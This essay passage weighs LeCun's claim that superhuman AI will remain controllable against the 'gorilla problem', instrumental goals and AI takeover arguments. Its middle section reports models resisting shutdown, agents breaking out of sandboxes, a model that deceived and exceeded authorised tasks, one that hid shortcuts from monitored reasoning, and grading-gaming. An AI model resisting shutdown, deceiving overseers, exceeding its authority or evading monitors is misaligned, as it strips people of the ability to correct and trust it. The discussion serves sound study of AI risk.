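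Some of its other suggestions would make the agent harder to control. The paper mentions hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity as possible drives. An agent that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it. Curiosity would be hard to leave out, because it helps the agent learn. In a discussion with Manyika, LeCun describes something similar, saying that future AI should be able to tell when its predictions are uncertain and then try the action to see what happens. A curious agent might not want to wait for permission before trying something.

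Byrnes also considers an objection that fits LeCun's comparison with employees. Human employees feel hunger, pain and curiosity, yet they are often lovely to work with, so perhaps people only need to treat their AI systems well. He replies that kind treatment works on most people because they also have built-in drives towards friendship and fairness. Someone without those drives may cooperate while it benefits them and then betray you. For kind treatment to work on AI systems, engineers would have to build those drives into them, and he says nobody knows how the drives work in the human brain.

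Since the paper gives little detail, Byrnes guesses at how LeCun might do it. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether nearby humans were happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict the scores, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes thinks this would fail because the robot might learn to get high scores without improving human welfare. It might make strange videos of happy people to watch on a loop, or keep people drugged so that they went on thanking it.

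Searching for plans makes such failures more likely. Suppose the score badly overrates one plan in 10,000. A system that considers a single plan will almost never encounter an overrated one. A system that compares 100,000 plans will find about ten, and it will probably choose one of them because it picks the plan with the best score. Bengio pointed out much the same weakness in 2019, when LeCun proposed using AI to judge AI.

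Byrnes admits that LeCun may have had something else in mind. But LeCun's Harvard slides support Byrnes's main point, because they list learning the cost modules as a problem still to be solved, along with preventing bad plans in situations where the world model is unreliable. The two mostly disagree about how hard the problem is and when to solve it. LeCun told Griffiths that demanding safe AI before anyone has designed human-level AI is like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. Byrnes thinks researchers already know enough to start, and should solve this problem before building the rest of the system.

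### How agents behaved in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 language models were working as agents, so researchers could watch what they did when a task conflicted with an order. The test closest to the coffee robot came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a set of simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, even when they were instructed not to.

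In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the prompt said clearly that accepting shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. They attribute the earlier resistance to the model misjudging which of two instructions took priority. Russell's agent would not have changed its behaviour so easily, because an order matters to it only if its objective gives the order some weight. These experiments test obedience, and give little evidence that models value survival for its own sake. But the Palisade results show that a model can put its task ahead of accepting shutdown without anyone designing it to.

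The most serious incident came in July 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that this and the year's other incidents were "totally preventable", and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint that week, and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had also held OpenAI's management responsible.

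LeCun thinks the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, which could mean two things. If they were assigned to break into computers and reached real ones by mistake, the fault lay in the containment, and the incident reveals little about what AI systems want or whether they obey. If they had some other assignment and broke in to help complete it, they were pursuing an instrumental goal. Neither possibility requires that they wanted to dominate anyone, but the second is what Russell warned about, and LeCun's explanation doesn't rule it out.

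Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, describes current AI in similar terms but draws the opposite conclusion. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him saying that the systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". Hinton fears that such a goal could lead an AI to subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. LeCun finds a machine that pursues its given goal reassuring because people choose the goal, but the coffee robot shows that this isn't enough, since its owner also chose its goal.

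The Hugging Face intrusion is more damaging to the design claim. In 2019 LeCun thought it fantastical that people able to build very powerful machines would neglect the safeguards. In 2026 he said that a leading AI company had put its agents in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He can still reply that companies can fix sandboxes and that the intrusion didn't threaten humanity. But he can no longer assume that anyone clever enough to build such machines will be careful with them. His own plan also depends on sandboxes, because in the Harvard slides he proposes to get objectives right by trial and error in sandboxed systems.

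According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul in October that today's AI mostly repeats what humans already know, except in mathematics and software development. Software development is a large exception here, because agents need similar skills to break into computers.

The agents of 2026 were not built to LeCun's design, so their successes and failures are not evidence for or against it. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry, so at least one component of the design is under construction.

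OpenAI described another incident in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures are more like the restraints on human staff than the temperament LeCun promises. They don't depend on what an AI wants, and they would work on a disobedient one as long as it couldn't get around them.

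OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, found that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised.

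This is direct evidence about obedience. A model that exceeds its authority may be overeager to finish the job, like an assistant who signs a contract while the boss is out. Deception is more worrying, because a boss can't correct what she doesn't know about. Neither fault shows a desire for power, but if an overeager model were also hiding things, people might find it hard to tell its overeagerness from such a desire.

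The decision not to release the model also supports LeCun. He had told Griffiths that if people couldn't make AI safe they wouldn't build it, just as the United States gave up its plans for nuclear-powered rockets. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, held it back, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But it found the faults only after it had built the model. Building a model before finding its faults is acceptable if testers can contain it, but much less so if it might escape during the tests.

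Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accident that resembles the coffee robot's unpenalised distraction. During a training run, engineers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because the penalty applied to what the model wrote, the model learned to write something else. This is evidence of how training can go wrong, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the model had any goal beyond a good score.

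The same report also contains some evidence in LeCun's favour. Google set up tests that tempted Gemini 4 Argon to sabotage the systems monitoring it, and it didn't, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A model that wanted to escape human control would have had an obvious reason to sabotage its monitors, so the result is some evidence that this one had no such aim, or at least didn't act on it when it had the chance. But a very capable model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

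Most of the evidence that AI systems take direction comes from ordinary work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line, which is very close to the arrangement LeCun predicted. But Claude, like most human employees, does this work for people who check it and can reject it.

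## The reply from human dominance over other species

LeCun's evidence is mostly about how clever people relate to other people. His critics usually start from how people relate to other animals, and their favourite example is the gorilla. A male gorilla is much stronger than any man, but whether gorillas survive depends on where people farm and mine and what they will pay to protect a forest. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, hunting and land clearance had reduced the mountain gorillas to about 250 by the early 1980s. Rangers and vets have since helped them recover to about 600, and the gorillas had very little influence over the decline or the recovery.

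Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas, far more than gorillas do.
2. They can do so because they are more intelligent, since they are certainly not stronger.
3. A superhuman AI could exceed humans in intelligence as much as humans exceed gorillas.
4. So a superhuman AI could decide what happens to humans.

The conclusion is only about what an AI could do. It might treat people as badly as poachers treat gorillas or as well as the vets do, and a reason for treating them badly needs a separate source, such as the instrumental goals in Russell's coffee example. But if the argument works, it refutes the ability claim, that being cleverer doesn't bring power. LeCun already expects AI to overtake people in every domain, though he hasn't said by how much. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether intelligence put humans in charge of gorillas.

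### From Butler to Yudkowsky

The novelist Samuel Butler made the comparison in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He suggested that machines were evolving and that people would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". Turing (1951) referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

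In another broadcast that year, Turing compared the danger to that of being overtaken by pigs or rats. He thought this was possible in theory, but said people no longer worried about it because they had lived with these animals for so long without them getting much cleverer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. He called the human advantage in general intelligence modest, and said it had compounded because each generation built on the work of the one before. He also noted that humans have an advantage gorillas never had, because humans get to build the superintelligence.

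Stuart Russell gave the argument its usual name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and Russell doubted that gorillas would be pleased about this if they could consider it. He asked whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. Shortform, which publishes book summaries, describes the difficulty in Russell's book as keeping AI systems' goals in harmony with human ones, rather than any malevolence in the systems.

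Max Tegmark told Griffiths in 2023 that when humans have driven other species extinct, they have usually been pursuing some unrelated goal, as in his example of the rainforest loggers. He called losing control the first step towards a species' extinction, and thought the outlook was even worse for a species that had also become economically useless to whatever was in control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at MIRI, open the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a parable in which gods compete for dominion over the Earth, one with tigers, another with redwood trees. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won, although hominids are few and have no claws or armour. The parable illustrates well that nobody looking at early humans would have guessed how things turned out, but it isn't evidence about why they turned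 out that way.

### The scale of human dominance

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon each kind of living thing contains. Plants contain most of the total, and people contain about 0.01%. Of the carbon in mammals, however, 36% is in people, 60% is in livestock, and 4% is in wild mammals, including whales.

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) revised the estimate for wild mammals, this time in live weight. Its figures agree fairly well with the earlier ones.

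| | Carbon, million tonnes (2018) | Live weight, million tonnes (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 390 |
| Livestock | 100 | 630 |
| Wild sea mammals | 4 | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 3 | 20 |

By the later estimate, there are only about 2.5 kilograms of wild land mammal for each person. In 2025 the same research group estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals together. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals weigh less than half of what they did in 1850.

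Weight by itself is a poor measure of power. Insects, spiders and crustaceans contain about 17 times as much carbon as people do, and the world's cattle weigh slightly more than its people, who control them. But there are so many cattle because people breed them, and so few wild mammals because people hunted them and took over their land. So the figures are good evidence for the first premise, at least for large animals.

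### Whether intelligence is the cause

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. By that definition, the species that steers the world most will necessarily look the most intelligent. Patel's example of Stalin raises a similar problem. To test whether intelligence made humans dominant, researchers need to measure some mental ability separately from its results.

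*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for more than 95% of that time there were at most a few million people. Suppose there were five million just before farming began, weighing 50 kilograms each. Together they would have weighed about a five-hundredth of what Bar-On and colleagues estimate wild land mammals weighed before the great extinctions of the ice age. People now weigh about 20 times as much in total as wild land mammals, so the ratio has grown roughly 10,000-fold. Human brains have not grown in that time, so better individual brains can't explain the change.

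Still, early people were dangerous even in small numbers. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300 and found the moa, giant flightless birds that had never encountered humans. Within about 150 years they had hunted the moa to extinction, when the country probably had only a couple of thousand people. The settlers had no metal or writing, but they had ocean-going canoes, fire and knowledge of how to use them that had been passed down over several thousand years.

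Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared individual abilities more directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about objects and involved tasks such as keeping track of a reward hidden under one of several cups or judging which of two amounts was larger. On these tests, the children and chimpanzees each got 68% right, and the orangutans 59%.

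Other tests measured social skills, such as following a pointing finger or working out what a person was trying to do. The children got 74% of these right, about twice the score of either kind of ape. The gap was widest in social learning, where an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube using a method that was hard to discover alone. Most of the children copied the method, but hardly any of the apes did.

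Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the tests favoured the children, who were watching a member of their own species and often had a parent beside them, while the apes had to read the signals of a different species. That could explain part of the gap in the social tests. If anything, it makes the apes' equal performance on the object tests more impressive. An older child would easily beat the apes at those too, but by then other people have spent years explaining things to her. Herrmann and colleagues thought early social skills let children learn what their group knows in this way.

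In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that accumulated culture is the main reason for human success, and that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in most of the places people live. Their best example is the expedition of the British explorer John Franklin, whose ships got stuck in the Arctic ice in the 1840s. His crew spent three winters in the Arctic, the last two near King William Island, and all eventually died. The Inuit had lived around that island for centuries. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had plenty of time to think, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes.

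Culture can also disappear while everyone's intelligence stays the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and their numbers declined. They relearned these skills from other Inuit who arrived some forty years later, rather than reinventing them.

Steven Pinker gives reasoning more of the credit. In *The cognitive niche* (2010) he argues that humans evolved to combine language, cooperation, and reasoning about cause and effect, and that each makes the others more valuable. For example, a hunter who works out where the deer will be can tell his companions and lose almost nothing by doing so. Pinker argues that other species cope badly with humans because they can evolve better defences only over many generations, whereas people can invent a trap or a poison within one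 lifetime and improve it when it fails.

A strong version of Pinker's view has trouble explaining why Franklin's crew died even though they could reason, talk and cooperate. But somebody must have invented the seal-hunting methods, even if it took many people making small improvements, and blind copying would not have produced a kayak. Boyd and colleagues seem right that the accumulation of knowledge explains how human power grew over time, but Pinker's account better explains where the useful knowledge came from.

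Defenders of the gorilla argument can reasonably reply that the capacity for culture is itself a mental ability. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, in their home alongside their baby son, Donald. For months Gua matched or outdid him at many things. But she never learned to say a word, and by the time the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, Donald had started imitating her food calls. Gua had the same access to human culture as Donald but could not use most of it.

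The second premise therefore still holds, but reasoning ability alone does not explain human dominance. Humans dominate gorillas because of several mental abilities, of which learning from others is probably the most important. A machine that reasoned better than any single person would not yet have the advantage over humanity that humans have over gorillas, because it would face the combined knowledge and abilities of billions of people. François Chollet's remark about the clever human raised in the jungle lends this point some support.

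Machines may reach that threshold more easily than people did. Turing expected machines to take control because they don't die and can learn from one another, and both traits should also help them accumulate knowledge quickly. The Polar Inuit, by contrast, lost their kayaks because the people who could make them died. In his 2023 interviews, Griffiths credited Geoffrey Hinton with the point that once one machine has learned something, the others can have it immediately. AI systems also learn from an enormous written record that took people thousands of years to produce.

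LeCun doubts the written record is worth so much. He told TIME in 2024 that most human knowledge is not in text, and people acquire much of it in the first year of life, before they can speak. If he is right, a system trained on text starts with less of human culture than it appears to. But he wants to fill this gap by training systems on video until they understand how the world works. If that succeeds, AI will have more of what made humans dominant.

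### LeCun's orangutans

LeCun described the argument from other species himself in 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that more intelligent species seem to end up dominating others in nature and even wiping them out, sometimes by design and sometimes by mistake. People infer from this that a more intelligent AI would eliminate humans, if only because it didn't care about them. LeCun called this inference "preposterous".

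His first reason was that AI systems will not be a species that competes with ours. His second was that AI will lack the drive to dominate. He listed humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves as having this drive, but not orangutans, which he called "as smart as we are, almost".

This answers only the part of the argument about deliberate domination. He had just mentioned accidental extinction, which can happen without any wish to dominate. Orangutans are a poor example here, because people are wiping them out without wanting to rule them. Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost nearly 150,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Loggers, miners and palm oil companies cleared some of the forest, and people also killed many orangutans for food or because they raided crops.

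The same is true of most of the damage people do to other species. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, ranked changes in how people use land as the largest cause of nature's decline on land, ahead of hunting and logging. Even hunters mostly want meat or money, and the Polynesian settlers hunted the moa for food, not out of hostility.

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun denied that large-scale harm could come about this way, saying that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed. Fossil-fuel companies caused it while pursuing profit. Extinctions caused by humans provide far more examples, since people have rarely set out to make an animal extinct.

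Anthony Zador made a subtler point in that debate. He thought people fixate on killing because it is one of the main solutions humans turn to, and said it is not particularly common in nature. That may well be a fair criticism of Russell's coffee robot, which plans to kill a person. It doesn't apply to Tegmark's loggers, who are not killing to solve a problem.

LeCun's list of animals with the drive to dominate is also evidence against his argument. If the drive explained who controls whom, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves ought to be doing better than orangutans, yet people exterminated wolves across most of western Europe. Perrigo told LeCun that humans, rather than orangutans, were the dominant species because orangutans lacked the drive. This concedes too much, because baboons have the drive too but lack whatever lets humans invent traps and pass on the design.

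LeCun's claim that orangutans are nearly as smart as people makes his position even harder to defend. Herrmann and colleagues' object tests give the claim some support, since the orangutans weren't far behind the children. But if the gap is small, it was still enough to give humans control over whether orangutans survive, and an AI might not need to be much smarter than people to have the same power over them.

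He had told Fridman a few minutes earlier that one can't really say which of two beings is more intelligent, because intelligence is a collection of many skills. Orangutans, for instance, are better than people at surviving in a forest. According to Digital Watch, he made a similar argument in February 2026, when he said that no test would reveal whether machines were more intelligent than humans. The objection is reasonable against ranking orangutans and people on a single scale, though it is hard to reconcile with "almost". It is much weaker against superhuman AI as he describes it. If each of two systems is better at some things, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent, but LeCun expects AI to be better at everything people can do.

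LeCun argued in 2019 that instrumental goals must be weak because orangutans don't dominate one another. This argument fails because an orangutan feeds alone on scattered fruit and gains little from giving orders, so it has no instrumental reason to dominate others. Its behaviour therefore can't show how strongly an animal or machine that had such a reason would act on it.

### The apex species and the virus

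LeCun defines the apex species as the one that sets the overall agenda. The definition is unobjectionable, but it doesn't explain how humans came to set the agenda or why they would keep setting it once something else was more capable.

It also fits the relation between people and animals rather badly. People don't set an agenda for gorillas, who decide for themselves what to eat and when to move on. Nobody gives gorillas orders, and they wouldn't follow any. People have power over them without authority, mainly because people can change the forest where they live. An AI could have this kind of power over people who still held elections and board meetings and believed they were setting the agenda.

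According to The Decoder, LeCun also answers that AI is not designed to fight for the same resources as humans and would live in symbiosis with them. Humans and gorillas mostly want different things too, but farmers still clear gorilla habitat to grow crops, and they would do so even if gorillas needed no food. One shared resource is enough to cause conflict, and AI systems use electricity and machines that take up land.

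LeCun's other example from nature is the virus, which he described in the 2019 debate as "infinitely less intelligent than you" but still able to kill you. He meant that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that attacking it wouldn't take much intelligence. He is right that the less intelligent side can do terrible harm, as Covid did when it killed millions of people.

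A virus that kills people doesn't control them, and people can defeat it over time. Smallpox killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century. Doctors then worked out that they could stop an outbreak by vaccinating everyone around each case, and the last natural infection was in 1977. The virus could respond only by mutating, which was too slow. Pinker makes this point about species that can improve their defences only by evolving, but people might be the ones who respond too slowly in a struggle with a much faster thinker.

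In LeCun's comparison, people are the virus and the machine is the patient. Viruses succeed because they make enormous numbers of copies of themselves and are hard to find. People attacking a data centre can't do either, but software can do both, so the example may describe a rogue AI better than the people trying to stop one.

An AI may also be dangerous well before it is superhuman. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the moment when machines reach human-level intelligence and would benefit from more evolutionary thinking. If AI can be dangerous before that point, intelligence is only one route to harm, and the gorilla argument is an incomplete account of the danger. That doesn't make LeCun's example a reason to feel safe.

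### Rats, mosquitoes and emus

Human control over other species has limits. The emus that Cegłowski mentions were eating wheat in Western Australia in 1932. There were about 20,000 of them, and the army sent soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The birds scattered whenever the shooting started. After about a month, the officer in charge claimed 986 kills, at ten rounds each, and the army withdrew.

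The emus' victory didn't last. The government offered a bounty instead, and hunters claimed it for more than 57,000 birds in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences. Smaller kinds of emu lived on King Island and Kangaroo Island, but both were extinct within a few decades of settlers and sealers arriving. Emus are still common on the mainland largely because Australians have no strong reason to get rid of them.

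Mosquitoes are a more serious exception. The malaria they carry still kills about 600,000 people a year, despite determined and expensive efforts to fight them. The United States eliminated malaria by 1951 with drainage and insecticide. By the early 1960s, a similar campaign had cleared the mosquito that spreads yellow fever from 18 countries in the Americas, but the mosquito returned when the spraying lapsed. People have had similarly mixed results with rats. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept them out since the 1950s, and conservationists cleared them from the island of South Georgia, but nobody has come close to clearing them from a large city.

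These failures are a good reason not to treat greater intelligence as unlimited power. The animals that escape human control tend to be small, breed quickly and live on what people leave behind. Humans breed slowly and depend on farms, power stations and water supplies that are easy to find, which makes them more like gorillas. But there are eight billion humans, spread across every continent, and they can plan, which gorillas and mosquitoes cannot do, so an AI trying to eliminate them might need a very long time.

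That offers some reassurance about extinction but very little about control. New York's rats have survived every campaign against them, yet they have no influence over how people run the city. LeCun says that people will be the boss, which would require them to control AI as well as survive it.

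## Whether AI is more like a clever person or another species

LeCun compares superhuman AI to a clever employee, while his critics compare it to humans, with us in the position of gorillas. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI, so both sides are arguing by analogy with relationships they know. An AI could resemble an employee in some respects and a new species in others, and in a few it resembles neither.

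### How far apart Einstein and the village idiot are

An employee who is cleverer than her boss has the same kind of brain as he does. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that this makes the difference between them tiny. He wrote that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal socially only with other humans. In his lectures, he drew a line that continued to the right of Einstein. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein were all near the left end, with the last two side by side. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot.

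If he is right, everything we have learned about clever people in offices covers only a very narrow range of intelligence, and we could infer little from it about a machine far above that range.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture. He had grown up on science fiction about minds the size of planets, and he admitted that reasoning from such stories is a fallacy. His more serious argument was that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, such as a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But a mouse also has these parts, so counting them would put the mouse next to Einstein too.

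It is hard to say who is right because the line has no units. Perhaps Einstein's brain differed very little from other people's and success in physics depends enormously on small differences, or perhaps it differed a great deal and success grows in proportion. Both descriptions fit the same facts and differ only in the scale they use. IQ scores don't help because they are based on a person's rank. Someone with an IQ of 145 outscores about 99.9% of people, but that doesn't mean she has 45% more of anything than the average person.

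Chess does have a scale with units. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much in games between them. A modest club player might be rated 1,400, and the best human players reach about 2,850. The best programs are rated around 3,600, although they earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the comparison is rough. The range from the club player to the best humans is therefore about twice as wide as the gap between the best humans and the best programs. Programs took about thirty years to cross that human range, from 1967, when one first entered human tournaments and played at about club level, to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

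Hofstadter's picture fits chess better than Yudkowsky's does, but the champion would still score only about one point in 76 games against the best program. So to beat people consistently at something, an AI wouldn't have to be as far above them as they are above gorillas. Unlike chess, though, which has no luck or allies, most struggles for power have plenty of both.

No such scale exists for intelligence in general, so nobody can say how far ahead of people LeCun's superhuman AI would be. Yudkowsky gives some reason to think that minds could be much more intelligent than Einstein's. He points out that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, and that their brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat. This is a fair point, but we can't infer from it how quickly machines will reach that level.

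The first superhuman systems would presumably be only a little ahead of the best people, so in this respect they would be more like a clever employee than another species. That comparison would fit less well as they improved.

### One mind or a population

People can copy software but not employees. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that copying would make AI dangerous even if each copy were no cleverer than a person.

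Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used to create the system could then run it for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Its owner could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky calculated that this would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, so he thought their number might soon reach billions.

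The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on how much less computation a system needs to run than to train. Language models like those built in 2024 give a much lower figure. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token (a fragment of a word) as writing does. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same computation would have produced about 45 trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 1.6 billion in a year, so that computation could run about 28,000 copies for a year. That is about as many as the staff of a large company, while Karnofsky's figure is comparable to the population of a large country. Neither figure is an upper limit, because companies can run a model on far more computers than they used to train it.

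LeCun expects everyone to have a staff of intelligent machines, so he can hardly object that there won't be many of them. If eight billion people had five agents each, there would be 40 billion.

It is less clear how much power AI systems would gain from their numbers. The United States has more than 300 million people, many of them highly skilled, but it doesn't rule the rest of the world. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason to other essays. His conclusion is about what such a population could do if it worked together.

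When Griffiths interviewed him in 2023, LeCun addressed the related worry that bad actors will have powerful AI. He said good people will have more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. Karnofsky thinks this kind of balance is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI, but that it fails if AI systems are willing to side with one another against people, because the good people's AI would then be working against them.

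Copies of one model might well be worse than human staff at exposing each other's deception. The kings Weber described relied on ambitious rivals to expose each other, and the rivals were different people with different interests. If a fault in training makes an AI deceive its owner, the copy that checks its work has the same fault.

But copying also gives people an advantage that no employer has had. Before releasing a model, developers can test how a thousand copies of it behave when they have a chance to misbehave, which a company can't do with a job applicant. If developers find a fault later, they can replace every copy. Even if the model sometimes recognises the tests, they still know much more about it than a boss knows about a new deputy.

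Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if people ran only a few human-level systems, because most of the world's computers would then be available to any that escaped. The researcher Carl Shulman has called this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on such enormous numbers of copies. That seems right, since even a few thousand capable agents with stolen money and no fixed location would be a serious problem for the police.

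Biologists have already used AI agents in large numbers. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. The search took 21 hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). That is about 20,000 agent-hours, which equals ten years of full-time work for one person, although an agent may accomplish much more or much less in an hour than a biologist would. The agents found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. It has repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

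Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his old team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. On either account, there were as many agents as people in a small population, and they took direction as staff do.

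### Why intelligence may pay groups more than individuals

If AI is better compared to a population than to a person, evidence about clever individuals may be the wrong evidence. Patel argues this by citing the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Patel's explanation is that intelligence benefits others too, because people in cleverer societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like space shuttles.

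The space shuttle Challenger is an example of how a spillover can work. It broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and the economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the seal. Suppose making a product takes 20 workers, each responsible for one step, and a single mistake ruins it. If each worker gets their step right 95% of the time, 36% of the products work (0.95²⁰). Replacing one worker with someone who is right 99% of the time raises that to only 37%, while replacing all 20 raises it to 82%.

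In this factory, one excellent worker is hardly worth a pay rise, but a team of them more than doubles the output. Employers can rarely hire 20 excellent people for the same production line. With AI, they could copy one excellent worker 20 times within a day, so AI might routinely bring the gains that people get only from unusually able groups.

The national figures are weaker evidence than the factory example. Some of the pattern Jones found would appear without any spillover, because luck has a large effect on one person's income but mostly cancels out over millions of people. Jones has also used unreliable scores, from a collection that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. It relied on small, unrepresentative samples for many countries and on guesses based on neighbouring countries for many others. Researchers who later reviewed more of the African studies found averages more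 than ten points higher.

Even perfectly accurate test scores wouldn't show what causes what. Schooling, food and health all raise test results, and rich countries have more of all three. Institutions can also matter far more than ability. Korea was a single country until 1945, and South Koreans now have more than 20 times the income of North Koreans, a difference that intelligence doesn't plausibly explain.

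Patel's general point doesn't depend on the national data, since a thousand engineers can obviously do things that one can't. He illustrates it with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like Trevithick in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Patel argues that this helped it build a global empire.

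The example also favours LeCun in one respect. The people who ran the British Empire were mostly landowners, merchants and officers. Engineers made the country powerful without ruling it, even as a group, and the benefits of their intelligence went largely to people who knew much less about steam power. A population of brilliant machines might similarly make its owners powerful.

Some engineers did do well. James Watt died rich because he held a patent on his improved steam engine and had a partner, Matthew Boulton, who knew how to run a business. At present an AI can't own a patent or anything else, so a person or company would have to hold its gains and would have a say in how to use them.

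Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everybody. In his view, then, firms would hold the power, but this doesn't settle whether people would still run them.

### Power that people can withhold

An AI's starting position is unlike that of either an employee or an early human.

| | Clever employee | Humans among gorillas | Superhuman AI |
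|---|---|---|---|
| What shaped its aims | Evolution and upbringing | Evolution and culture | Training by developers, with imperfect control |
| What it needs from the weaker side | Pay and permission | Nothing | Electricity, chips and repairs, at least at first |
| Its legal standing | The same rights as the boss | Humans write the law | None |
| Whether the weaker side can stop it | Yes, by dismissing the employee | No | Yes, while people control the computers |

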